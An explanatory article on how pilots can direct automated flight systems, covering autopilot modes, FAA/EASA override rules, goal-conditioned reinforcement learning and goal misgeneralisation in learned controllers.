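# How pilots can direct machine-learning flight automation

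## What does it mean to direct a flight assistant?

Flight automation is equipment that does part of a pilot's work, such as holding the aircraft steady, following a route or setting engine power. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) recounts that Sir Hiram Maxim patented a stabilising device in 1891, twelve years before the first powered flight, and that by the 1930s fliers considered autopilots essential for long distances. Engineers write down in advance how these devices should respond to each setting. With machine learning, engineers instead let a program practise a task, usually in simulation, and keep the behaviour that scores well. This raises the question of whether a pilot can still give such a system an instruction in the middle of its work and count on the aircraft to follow it.

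Human-factors researchers use "directability" to mean the degree to which a person can redirect an automated system while it is working, without taking over the task. Any instruction the pilot gives during that time is a directive.

Suppose an airliner is descending from 24,000 ft towards an airport behind a mountain ridge. A machine-learning assistant chooses the headings, heights and speeds, and an ordinary autopilot moves the control surfaces to match. The captain sets a minimum height of 9,000 ft until the aircraft is past the ridge. A few minutes later the air turns rough, and she asks for a smoother route. When the assistant's display shows a left turn as the next step, she rejects it because a controller has just told her about traffic on that side. Then the airport closes its runway, and she changes the destination.

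Descent is a reasonable test case for these ideas. Billings notes that cleared flight paths change most often during descent into the busy airspace around an airport. He also cites field studies in which automation seemed to reduce pilots' work in cruise, when they had little to do, and add to it in climbs and descents, when they were already busy.

### From command to directability

Billings, writing for NASA, based his philosophy of cockpit automation on the principle that the "human operator must be in command." He treated this as an axiom of civil aviation because United States regulations give the pilot in command responsibility for the flight and almost unlimited authority over it. To command, the pilot must take an active part in the flight, which requires information about it, including what the automation is doing. Monitoring works only if the automation normally behaves predictably,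 the pilot has some information about what it is set to do, and it has some information about what the pilot intends. Billings also wanted automation to be dependable, by which he meant that it should do what the pilot orders, never do what the pilot has forbidden, and never make the situation worse.

Command in this sense is largely a matter of authority, but a pilot can have full authority and still lack a convenient way to use it. When Billings was writing, pilots could change the route in the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. The typing was so cumbersome, though, that they often switched to a simpler level of automation instead.

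In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers must build two characteristics into an automated system from the start, which they called observability and directability. Observability means that users can see what the system is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process it controls. Directability means that users can redirect the system's activities fluently when they see a need to intervene. A pilot who has to type for two minutes to change the route during a descent can redirect the system, but not fluently.

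The two characteristics depend on each other. In the invented case, the captain can reject the left turn only because the display shows it before the aircraft banks. But putting data on a screen may not be enough. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, and found that crews mostly discovered they had misunderstood the automation when the aircraft behaved oddly, even though the cockpit displays had shown the automation's state all along.

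Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, made the idea mutual. They argued that people who work together can each deliberately assess and modify what the others do as conditions and priorities change. They wanted software agents (programs that act with some independence) to do the same, and to signal when they cannot do their part. This is slightly at odds with Billings's view that command goes only one way. The two views are compatible in a cockpit if the assistant can report a problem and the captain still makes the decision. The assistant might report that it cannot stay above 9,000 ft and still reach the runway without an extra circuit.

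Klein and colleagues argued from concepts and examples, not from an experiment. They wrote that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the kind of agreement that people make when they work together. They also suggested that the more an agent adapts, the harder it may be to predict, a concern that applies directly to machine learning.

### Why switching off is the weakest form of direction

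Pilots need to be able to disengage the automation completely. Woods and Sarter paraphrase a remark from their discussions with airline training managers: "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." But disengaging is a very limited way to direct the system, because the pilot can only tell it to stop, not what to do instead, and must then take over the entire task.

Woods and Sarter describe the result as a system with only two states, fully automatic and fully manual. Either the machine does the whole job without using what the pilot knows, or the pilot takes over without the machine's help when the situation is already getting worse. They report that earlier work in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation had found this a poor way for people and machines to cooperate. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much it harms performance.

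For example, when ice on the wings makes lift uneven, an autopilot can compensate without giving the crew any sign until it nears the limit of its control authority. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may veer far off its path.

If the captain in the descent could only switch the assistant off, she would avoid the traffic on the left. But she would then be flying by hand in rough air, watching the 9,000 ft limit herself and looking for a new route while the controller waited for an answer.

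However, Woods and Sarter also heard of pilots who spent too long trying to make a mode do what they had programmed, when a more direct method would have worked. Adding ways to direct a system can give pilots more opportunities to make this mistake, so disengagement has to stay available as a last resort, however good the other means become.

### Four kinds of directive

The captain's four instructions differ in kind, which we can see by thinking of the assistant as choosing a path through the air. It has a set of possible paths, a score that ranks them, and a goal that the chosen path must reach.

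A **constraint** shrinks the set. If h(t) is the aircraft's height at time t, the captain's limit reads

h(t) ≥ 9,000 ft for every t until the aircraft passes the ridge.

A minimum height limit rules out every path that goes below it, but does not affect which of the remaining paths is best. Anyone with the height record can check afterwards whether the aircraft kept to the limit.

A **preference** changes the ranking. Suppose the assistant picks the path with the lowest total cost:

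cost = time + fuel + w × roughness

Here w is a weight that sets how much a bumpy ride counts. Asking for a smoother route amounts to raising w. Compliance is harder to judge than with a height limit, because a rough ride may still have been the smoothest one available. Pilots have long cared about smooth rides. Billings describes how early autopilots following radio beacons changed path abruptly as the aircraft passed over one. Pilots who took pride in a comfortable ride went back to steering by heading near the beacon, or turned the autopilot off.

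A **veto** rejects one option that the system has proposed and leaves the system to find another. It works only if the system shows the option in time, and its effect depends on what happens when the pilot doesn't answer. Billings distinguishes management by consent, in which automation needs the pilot's agreement before certain steps, from management by exception, in which it goes ahead unless the pilot objects. The Airbus A320 of his day used management by consent for programmed descents from cruise, which it would not begin until the pilot enabled them. A captain too busy to respond to a proposed left turn has in effect refused it under management by consent, but accepted it under management by exception. Billings also saw that pilots may come to give consent without thinking. A veto is also easy to misread, because it could rule out this turn, every left turn, or left turns until the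 traffic has gone.

With a **changed goal**, the captain replaces the endpoint that every path must reach. Air traffic control routinely imposes smaller changes of this kind on crews. A new destination can also make earlier directives unsuitable. If the route no longer crosses the ridge, the 9,000 ft limit is unnecessary, but different mountains may require a higher one.

Sorting directives this way also settles some conflicts between them. If the smoothest air is at 7,000 ft, the aircraft should stay out of that air until it has passed the ridge, because a preference only ranks the paths the constraint allows.

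### Three layers at which direction can act

Billings described the pilot's work as three nested control loops. In the inner loop, the pilot or the automation moves the control surfaces (the hinged panels on the wings and tail) to hold the aircraft's attitude. The intermediate loop controls the flight path (heading, height and speed), and the outer loop covers the mission plan (route and destination). Corrections become less frequent from the inner loop to the outer one. Attitude needs continuous attention, while a plan may stay unchanged for hours.

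A directive can concern one layer or several. The minimum height and the rejected turn concern the flight path, and the change of airport concerns the mission plan. The request for a smoother ride can concern more than one layer. The assistant could steer around the rough air. Automation could also soften gusts in the inner loop, as on the A320, where a load alleviation function moves surfaces on the wing.

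When a pilot gives direction at a high layer, the layers below change to match. A new destination produces new headings, which produce new movements of the control surfaces. But a pilot who only turns the aircraft by hand does not change the layers above, so the old plan remains in the computer. Billings points out that dropping to a lower layer may also remove some of the protection that the fully automatic configuration provided.

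These layers exist because engineers built them. A learned controller may take over one layer, as in the invented case, or all of them. If a single network turns sensor readings directly into movements of the control surfaces, it may contain no heading target for a pilot to change.

### What a learned policy is

Billings left room for automation with some capacity to learn and then proceed on its own, provided that the human kept the direction of it. Today the learned part is usually a policy: a function that maps what the system observes to an action. (Klein and colleagues use "policy" for something else, a rule by which people limit an agent's behaviour and which they can change while the agent runs.)

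For the descent, the observation might be a list of numbers: height, speed, position, wind, fuel, distance to the ridge. The action might be a target heading, a target height and a target speed. Between the two stands a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. In symbols,

action = π(observation; θ)

where π is the policy and θ stands for all the weights. Training means finding weights that produce good actions.

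"Good" needs a definition, and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning most concerned with control, the reward supplies it. The reward is a number that the simulator computes at each step. A designer might award 1 point for each mile of progress towards the airport, deduct half a point for each hard jolt, and deduct 1,000 for hitting the ground. Training then aims at the highest expected value of the discounted sum

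r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters more than one might think. With one step per second and γ = 0.99, a reward 100 seconds away counts for about 37% of its face value. One that is 20 minutes away counts for about six millionths, so a landing at the end of a long descent would hardly register.

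The weights start out random, so the simulated aircraft flies badly at first, which is one reason to begin in a simulator. In a common family of methods, the training program records each attempt, finds the actions that were followed by a better total than expected, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely in similar situations. It repeats this over a very large number of simulated descents. Engineers then usually freeze the weights before installing the policy on a real aircraft.

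Compare an ordinary autopilot that holds a selected height. A simplified version of its logic is one line:

commanded climb rate = k × (selected height − measured height)

The autopilot multiplies the altitude error by a constant, k, to get the climb rate. If k is 5 per minute and the aircraft is 100 ft low, the autopilot commands a climb of 500 ft per minute. When the pilot turns the knob, one number in this formula changes, and an engineer can point to the formula. Billings could therefore write that most automated flight control systems, considered individually, rest on fairly simple models that instructors can explain to pilots.

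A system with written logic can still be hard to direct. Woods and Sarter heard pilots ask questions such as "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" These pilots were flying with conventional automation, whose many modes interacted in ways that crews found hard to follow. The engineers, at least, could trace afterwards what each input had done.

A learned policy has no such line. The reward shaped the network's weights during training but has no effect once they are frozen, so even if a captain could edit it in mid-descent, the flight would not change. Her 9,000 ft minimum can affect the network's choice of action only if its designers gave it an input for minimum height and varied that height during training. Likewise, if every simulated descent ended at the same airport, training did not determine where the aircraft will go when she enters a different one.

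## How do pilots direct a conventional autopilot, and what can they count on?

A conventional autopilot has a written rule for every instruction it accepts. Pilots enter instructions for the next few minutes on the mode control panel, a row of knobs, buttons and number windows near the top of the instrument panel. They enter instructions for the rest of the route into the flight management system, using a keyboard and screen.

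Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a study for NASA of how pilots and automation share the work of a descent, describes two ways to set the autopilot's immediate targets for heading, height and speed. The pilot can set them directly on the panel, or the flight management system can derive them from a path it plans through waypoints, which are named positions on the route. In either case, the autopilot and the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, bring the aircraft to the targets.

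### Giving an instruction on the panel

Suppose the captain in the invented descent is still level at 24,000 ft when the controller clears her down to 10,000 ft. She first turns the altitude knob until the window reads 10,000. Johnson explains that crews must enter every altitude clearance this way, both as a reminder and to keep the automation from descending below the cleared altitude. The aircraft stays level until a descent mode uses the new target.

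She then picks a mode, which determines how the aircraft will get there. The automation controls height and speed mainly through pitch (the angle of the nose) and engine thrust, and each mode divides the work between them differently. The table is based on Johnson's account of the Boeing 747-400 in a descent. VNAV (vertical navigation) is the mode that flies the descent planned by the flight management system.

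| Mode | What pitch controls | What thrust does |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical Speed | the selected rate of descent | holds the selected speed |
| Flight Level Change | the selected speed | idles |
| Altitude Hold | a constant altitude | holds the selected speed |
| VNAV, path version | the planned vertical path | idles |
| VNAV, speed version | the planned descent speed | idles |

If the captain selects Vertical Speed and sets 1,750 ft/min, the autopilot holds that rate. In Flight Level Change, it holds the speed she selected, and the rate of descent is whatever results.

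Some modes take control immediately, while others arm first, waiting for a condition to be met before they engage. For example, a mode that follows the planned route over the ground may stay armed until the aircraft is close enough to join the route smoothly. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to meet the agency's autopilot rule. Under this guidance, Altitude Capture, the mode that levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude, should arm automatically.

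Next the captain reads the flight mode annunciator, a strip on her main flight display that shows which modes control roll, pitch and thrust. She can't rely on the button she pressed, because the mode may not have engaged. The FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) already rejected switch position as a mode indication for autopilots coupled to navigation equipment. The 2014 guidance recommends showing active and armed modes in different places and colours, with a flash or box for perhaps ten seconds when an armed mode engages. The crew should also be able to see when a mode fails to engage or arm.

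To intervene, the pilot can change a target or select another mode. Suppose she is flying east, on a heading of 090°, and wants to turn to 300° without turning towards the traffic on her left. The shorter turn is 150° to the left. If Heading Select is already active, she can turn the knob clockwise to 300° and the aircraft must turn right, even though that way is longer. But the FAA guidance also says that when a pilot first engages the mode, the aircraft should take the shorter turn to the selected heading. She therefore has to engage the mode before turning the knob. If none of this works, she can press a button on the control wheel to disengage the autopilot and fly by hand.

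### Constraints in the flight management system

A target on the panel applies from now on, whereas a flight management constraint usually applies at a particular waypoint. If h is the aircraft's height when it crosses the waypoint, the usual altitude constraints are:

- at 10,000 ft: h = 10,000, within a small tolerance
- at or above 10,000 ft: h ≥ 10,000
- at or below 12,000 ft: h ≤ 12,000
- an altitude window: 10,000 ≤ h ≤ 12,000

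A waypoint can also carry a speed limit or a required arrival time. An arrival time fixes the average ground speed. An aircraft 40 nautical miles from a waypoint must average 300 knots to arrive in eight minutes and about 267 knots to arrive in nine. Changing the speed also changes how fast the aircraft has to descend, so the computer has to consider the constraints together.

The captain wanted a limit that would hold all the way across the ridge. None of these crossing constraints quite provides that, but the altitude window on the panel comes closer. Under the FAA guidance, a VNAV descent should not pass through the altitude set there except on final approach to a runway. If she sets 9,000 ft, the planned descent should stop at that height even if the route calls for a lower one. She then has to remember to lower the setting once she is past the ridge.

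### Working out the descent

Now suppose that the controller wants the aircraft at 10,000 ft when it crosses a waypoint 40 nautical miles ahead. It has to lose 14,000 ft:

14,000 ft ÷ 40 miles = 350 ft per mile

A nautical mile is about 6,076 ft, so the path slopes down at arctan(350 ÷ 6,076), or about 3.3 degrees. At a groundspeed of 300 knots the aircraft covers 5 miles a minute:

350 ft per mile × 5 miles per minute = 1,750 ft/min

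The captain could dial 1,750 ft/min into the panel, but that rate works only if the groundspeed stays at 300 knots. With a 40-knot tailwind, the aircraft would reach the waypoint in about seven minutes instead of eight and cross it roughly 1,650 ft too high. The autopilot would have held the rate she selected, since Vertical Speed mode doesn't take the waypoint into account.

VNAV takes account of it but can't make every descent possible. Suppose this aircraft, with its engines idling, loses 380 ft per mile in still air at 300 knots, so it can achieve the required 350 ft. With the same tailwind, it travels further over the ground for each foot it loses and descends only about 335 ft per mile. If it held its speed, the aircraft would cross the waypoint almost 600 ft too high. A late clearance causes the same problem. If the controller kept the captain at 24,000 ft for another two minutes in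 still air, she would have 30 miles left and would need to lose 467 ft per mile, a slope of 4.4 degrees and a descent rate of 2,333 ft/min.

Johnson describes how the automation responds to an unexpected tailwind. It lowers the nose to stay on the planned path, which makes the aircraft speed up. When the aircraft is 10 knots faster than planned, the display shows "DRAG REQUIRED", and the pilot has to raise the speed brakes, panels that increase drag. If that isn't enough and the aircraft gets more than 400 ft from the path, VNAV switches from its path mode to its speed mode. It then holds the target speed and no longer tries to meet the altitude restrictions. The pilot is responsible for telling the controller.

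The message is useful but incomplete. It indicates that more drag is needed but not which crossing restriction is at risk, and it appears only after the speed has risen. A better warning would appear when the controller gives the instruction, while the captain can still ask for a different one.

### Six properties of a dependable command

When these commands work well, they have six properties, which together make a reasonable yardstick for learned systems.

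The first is a small vocabulary. Most instructions are a heading, a height, a speed, a rate of descent or a limit at a waypoint, so pilots can learn them and engineers can test each one separately. But some requests can't be expressed in this vocabulary. The panel has no control for "smoother", so the captain has to decide which altitude or speed might give a better ride.

The commands also have fixed meanings. An altitude of 10,000 ft is the same target in calm air and in a storm, whoever selects it. Each command persists, so the number stays in the window and the captain doesn't have to keep repeating it to stop the aircraft from descending below it.

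A feasibility check compares the instruction with what the aircraft can do, and conventional automation does this only partly. The flight management system plans around its constraints and displays a message when the aircraft needs more drag, but a pilot may be able to select on the panel a vertical speed that the aircraft can't sustain. In its guidance, the FAA asks designers to consider that case because it can leave the aircraft flying too slowly or too fast.

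Visible acceptance means that the pilot can see whether an instruction has taken effect. On a conventional flight deck, she checks the target and the annunciator as well as the button. The last property is immediate release, which lets her take control with one press.

One could test a learned assistant for each of these, and an assistant that flies well may still fail every test. Testers could give it the 9,000 ft limit in a thousand different simulated descents and see whether it treats the limit the same way each time. They could check whether it still observes the limit ten minutes later, or ask for an impossible crossing and see whether it reports the problem before it starts to descend.

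### Where conventional automation falls short

Real flight decks don't always meet this standard, partly because the number of commands has grown. Johnson writes that a modern system may contain hundreds of control modes, some of which differ only subtly. Woods and Sarter report that airlines teach pilots a "basic" set of modes but disagree about which modes are basic, and that modes with the same purpose have different names on different flight decks. Pilots learn the remaining modes while flying regular airline service.

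The same command can also have different effects. One button engages VNAV, but the aircraft's response depends on its position relative to the planned path, the cleared altitude and other conditions. The annunciator shows only part of the reason for that response.

Pilots also can't always count on the autopilot to stop at or hold the selected altitude. If a pilot selects a climb and then sets an altitude below the aircraft, there is no target above to stop the climb. The FAA guidance therefore prefers designs in which the pilot has to set a new altitude before selecting the climb mode. Go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing, climbs even if the selected altitude is below the aircraft. In Altitude Hold, if the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed by more than about six knots, the automation may climb away from the selected altitude to slow down. These last two behaviors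 are deliberate and sensible, but the pilot has to know about them.

Altitude Capture may be active only briefly, but during that time the same pilot action can have a different effect from usual. The FAA reports that some versions have confused pilots, which may lead them to miss an assigned altitude. One remedy it accepts is to block most other vertical modes until the aircraft has levelled off, unless the pilot changes the target.

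Constraints can also disappear when the pilot edits the route. Because a crossing restriction belongs to a waypoint, flying direct to a later waypoint removes the restrictions at the ones in between. The controller may intend this, or may still expect the aircraft to be below 12,000 ft by then. In Johnson's computer simulations of arrivals, rerouting nullified the entire planned vertical profile, so Johnson excluded those flights when measuring deviations from the profile.

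Between 1992 and 1997, Sarter and Woods published a series of studies showing how such features affect pilots working with cockpit automation, including simulations in which crews flew a complete flight. They use "automation surprise" to describe cases where the aircraft does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. For example, it might fly past the point where the descent should have begun, or continue through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

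They found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. VNAV's change from path to speed can meet all three conditions, because no one presses a button at that moment, the logic is easy to forget, and the visible sign may be a few changed letters on the annunciator.

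Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Simulator studies show a variety of problems directly. In normal operations, similar breakdowns occur occasionally, mostly without significant consequences, and only a small number contribute to near misses or accidents. The simulator results are good evidence that the problems exist and that the automation's design helps to cause them, but they don't show how often a crew will meet one on an ordinary flight. Johnson cites a 1989 survey by Earl Wiener in which more than half of the pilots agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. The survey measured pilots' opinions, and the flight decks they were describing are now several decades old.

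In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, Barshi (2024) writes that aviation still struggles with automation surprises. He asks for displays that show when a change of state is about to happen and when the conditions for it are missing. Woods and Sarter doubted that minor adjustments to the annunciator would help much. They wanted displays that show the expected vertical path the way a moving map shows the route.

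### What the rules require for override and disengagement

Immediate release has the most detailed legal backing of the six properties. The US rule for large aeroplanes (eCFR, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*) requires a quick-disengagement control for the autopilot on each control wheel (or equivalent) and one for automatic thrust on the thrust levers. Under normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a minor disturbance that the crew can easily handle. Even in rare or abnormal conditions, recovery must not require exceptional skill or strength. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the system failed to disengage.

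After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must receive a visual and audible warning. Loss of automatic thrust calls for a caution. *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines a warning as an alert that requires an immediate response and a caution as one that requires immediate awareness and a later response.

The FAA defines an override as a crew action that opposes or alters what the automation is doing without first disengaging it, such as pulling back on the control wheel to avoid another aircraft. Under the rule, the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when pilots override it, and pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force.

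The guidance suggests that an autopilot should disengage when a pilot applies significant force, but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into a seat. On some aircraft 25 lb has proved a suitable threshold, with higher values for certain approaches and landings. The FAA also accepts autopilots that stay engaged, provided that the override creates no hazard. (How a learned assistant might blend its inputs with a pilot's is a separate problem.)

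The main hazard is that the aircraft can end up out of trim. An autopilot can trim the aircraft by slowly adjusting the horizontal tail, so that it doesn't have to hold a constant force on the controls. If the pilot pulls the nose up while the autopilot is still set to descend, the trim may keep moving nose-down. The pilot then has to pull harder, and the aircraft can pitch sharply when the autopilot disconnects or the pilot stops pulling as hard. The FAA listed hazardous out-of-trim conditions among its autopilot concerns in the Federal Register (1999), before it revised the rule in 2006.

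EASA proposed a European rule corresponding to the American one, but EASA and the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) have disagreed about how to satisfy it. The AAIB's *G-LGNO Safety Recommendation Document* (2016, last updated in 2024) recommends that an autopilot be considered to meet the override requirement only if it disengages under significant force and its trim does not oppose the pilot. EASA amended its guidance to say that trim should not oppose the crew in a way that causes unacceptable motion, but it still lets manufacturers reduce the risk with an alert and a crew procedure.

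The AAIB called this response "Not Adequate". It argued that alerts and procedures cannot overcome a pilot's instinctive reaction when the controls behave unexpectedly, and it saw no technical need to accept a less safe design. EASA's reason for the response was that some autopilots have no force sensors to trigger disengagement. In 2017, the FAA had made a similar point about older aircraft, but the Saab 2000 was the only type of large aeroplane it had found without any automatic protection against this conflict.

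For new designs, the AAIB has the stronger case. A pilot pulling hard on the controls has already given an instruction, and it seems unreasonable to make her read an alert before the automation gives way. In June 2024 the FAA told the AAIB that it had adopted the recommendation in its final revision, although the AAIB had not yet seen the wording. The revision is now part of the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014).

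## Can a learned controller take goals and preferences as inputs?

Researchers call it conditioning when designers give a learned policy an extra input for instructions and vary that input during training. The input can be a goal, such as a heading, or a preference, such as how much a smooth ride should count. (It can also be a cost limit or a logical formula.)

### One policy for many goals

A goal-conditioned policy has the form

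π(a | s, g)

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s when the goal is g. If g is a target heading, the same network can turn the aircraft to 090° or to 300°, depending on which heading it receives as input.

The drone simulator *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) provides a simple example, a task in which the network receives 16 numbers. Twelve give the drone's position, attitude and motion, and the other four give a target velocity and a target rate of turn. The reward falls as the drone's velocity moves further from the target. A network that ignored the four target numbers would score badly, because the other twelve don't indicate which velocity earns the reward. Training therefore pushes the network towards using the target numbers.

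*VVC-Gym* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, using two older ideas. One is the universal value function, which Schaul and colleagues proposed in 2015. An ordinary value function predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. A universal one, V(s, g), also takes the goal as an input, so a single network can predict the reward for any goal from any state.

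The other idea is hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017. Early in training, a policy almost never reaches its goal, so it gets few examples of success. Suppose the goal is a heading of 300° and the aircraft ends up on 270°. The training program can store a second copy of the attempt with 270° as the goal and recompute the reward, so that the copy shows a successful turn. This is legitimate because the aircraft's response to its controls doesn't depend on the goal.

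### How well these controllers fly

Learned controllers have tracked targets like those pilots set on a mode control panel since at least 2019. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2019) trained one to reach a given roll angle, pitch angle and airspeed. They compared it with a PID controller, the standard classical type, which works from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The learned controller reached and held the targets from more starting conditions and otherwise performed comparably.

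Gong and colleagues set a harder task, in which each goal combined a speed, a flight-path angle (how steeply the aircraft climbs or descends) and a heading. The steepest goals were 85° up or down, and headings could be up to 170° to either side. An attempt succeeded if the aircraft stayed close to all three targets for one second (ten consecutive steps) within the 400-step limit.

| Controller | Success rate |
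|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (two methods) | 0.04% and 1.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with relabelling | 8.3% |
| Hand-designed PID controller | 20.1% |
| Imitation of the PID controller's successes, then reinforcement learning | 38.3% |
| The same, with more and better demonstrations | 71.7% |

A goal input alone was clearly not enough, since the standard methods had one too. The PID figure is a weak benchmark because Gong and colleagues designed a simple controller to produce demonstrations and weren't trying to build the best classical one they could. An airliner also never needs to dive at 85°.

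On an easier version of the task, a network succeeded 90% of the time when it gave roll-rate, load and power commands and a conventional control law moved the elevator and ailerons. Success fell to 8% when the network moved the control surfaces itself. This is a good reason to keep the inner loop, which moves those surfaces, conventional.

Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a simulated F-16 and a simulated Hürjet, a Turkish jet trainer. Each policy received targets for roll, flight-path angle, yaw and Mach number that changed at every step to trace a manoeuvre such as a loop or a barrel roll. The researchers judged the results equal to a professional pilot's flying, but the claim is hard to check because they presented plots without summary error figures. Each policy learned a single type of manoeuvre, so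 being able to follow changing targets didn't mean that it could fly any manoeuvre a pilot requested.

These results all come from simulation. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports field experiments, so at least one learned attitude controller has flown on a drone. But *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of fixed-wing work that found most learned controllers are never used outside simulation.

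### Preferences as weights

To condition a policy on preferences, designers give it a list of weights, one for each objective:

w = (w_time, w_fuel, w_comfort), with the three weights adding up to 1

During training, the simulator computes a separate reward for each objective and adds them up using these weights. The program draws many weightings, so the network learns to fly differently under each.

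*User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics* (2022) applies a similar idea to drone racing. The network takes a user's setting and the drone's state as inputs, and outputs thrust and rotation commands. The experiments compared several ways of feeding in the setting, including one with a few discrete options instead of a continuous range.

Even a perfectly trained policy may be unable to give the pilot the compromise she wants. Suppose three routes save different amounts of time and fuel compared with the original plan:

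| Route | Time saved (minutes) | Fuel saved (tens of kg) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Neither A nor C beats B on both counts, and a captain who is a little late and a little short of fuel might well choose B. If w is the weight on time and 1 − w the weight on fuel, the scores are:

- A: 10w
- B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- C: 10(1 − w)

A scores at least 5 when w is at least 0.5, and C scores at least 5 when w is at most 0.5. B always scores 4, so the assistant never chooses it, whatever the weighting. As the captain turns the dial from fuel towards time, the assistant chooses C until the halfway point and then switches to A.

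On a graph of time saved against fuel saved, B lies below the straight line joining A and C, and a point below that line never has the highest weighted sum. A compromise that saved 6 of each would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

One alternative is to score each route by the smaller of its two savings, which gives A and C zero and B 4. Another is to turn part of the preference into a constraint. If the captain requires a saving of at least three minutes and then wants to save as much fuel as possible, this rules out C, and B beats A. But designers must choose such a rule before training, because a policy trained only on weighted sums has no input for it.

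The effect of a weight also depends on the units. If the designers measured fuel in single kilograms, C would score 100(1 − w), and A would win only when w was above about 0.91. The same dial position would then give a different route, so a pilot can't interpret "0.7 on time" without knowing which quantities the designers added and in what units.

### When the goal changes in flight

In the *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* task, the training program draws a new target at the start of each attempt and keeps it until the end. The policy is therefore trained on many goals but never on a change of goal during a flight, which is what a pilot's directive would cause.

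The most obvious risk is an abrupt command, because the goal can change faster than the aircraft can respond. Conventional automation has the same problem. Under the simplified altitude rule with k = 5 per minute, changing the selected height from 24,000 ft to 10,000 ft would command a descent of 70,000 ft/min, so engineers cap the rate. They can also cap a learned policy's commands or change its goal gradually. Cilan and colleagues deducted reward whenever successive commands differed sharply, to prevent oscillation. Such a penalty can teach a policy to respond smoothly to sudden goal changes only if training includes them.

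Some policies also have memory. Bøhn and colleagues found that giving their controller values from several previous time steps was among the most important factors in training it. Those values drop out after a few steps, but a recurrent network carries an internal summary through the flight, which can still reflect the old goal after the captain enters a new one. If the goal never changed within a training flight, the network could store it at the start and then stop using the input without losing any reward. Resetting the memory whenever the goal changes would avoid this, but would also discard useful information, such as an estimate of the wind.

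A pilot may also set a new goal when the aircraft is in a state that was never paired with that goal in training. Suppose the simulated training included steep left banks, but every right turn began in level flight. The captain could then ask for a right turn from a steep left bank, a combination the network was never trained on. *Q-WSL* (2024) cites studies in which a family of goal-conditioned methods performed below their best when the state and goal came from different training attempts. Reaching one goal can also make the next one harder to reach. An aircraft that arrives at 9,000 ft at high speed has met its altitude goal but may be unable to slow down in time for the next waypoint.

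Some results are encouraging. Gong and colleagues gave one trained policy three goals in turn (turn, accelerate, then climb), and it completed them. Cilan and colleagues started each manoeuvre in whatever state the last had left, and reported similar quality. But both tests used planned sequences, which are easier to handle than a captain changing her mind halfway through a turn. Designers who want to allow for such changes should change the goal at random moments in training, and test the policy with changes at the worst moments.

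### Learning something other than the goal

A policy can act in line with its goal input throughout training without having learned to follow it. For example, the designers of the descent assistant might always set the minimum height during training to 1,000 ft above the highest ground ahead. If the network also receives a terrain map, it could earn full reward by keeping 1,000 ft above that ground without using the minimum-height input at all. If a captain later entered a minimum of 9,000 ft over flat country because of traffic below, the assistant would still descend below 9,000 ft.

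Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a policy still acts competently in a new situation, but towards the wrong goal. The original experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end.

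More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success even when the coin was always at the end in training. But that agent kept learning in the test levels, without receiving rewards there, which an assistant with frozen weights couldn't do.

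*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed why a little variety in training may not be enough. Suppose every simulated descent scores between 0 and 1, and the captain's limit differs from the terrain rule in one descent out of 100. A policy that follows only the terrain rule loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may stop at that policy.

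They then trained agents in three maze tasks, varying how often the true goal and its stand-in differed. With standard training, the agents misgeneralised in two of the tasks until the two goals differed in about 10% of the training mazes. In the third task, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

They also tested training methods that seek out situations with high regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's own. In theory, a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret must do nearly as well as possible in any mix of situations the simulator can produce. These methods usually needed fewer separating cases, but still failed when such cases were very rare. In one task, a regret-based method did worse than standard training because it estimated the best achievable score badly.

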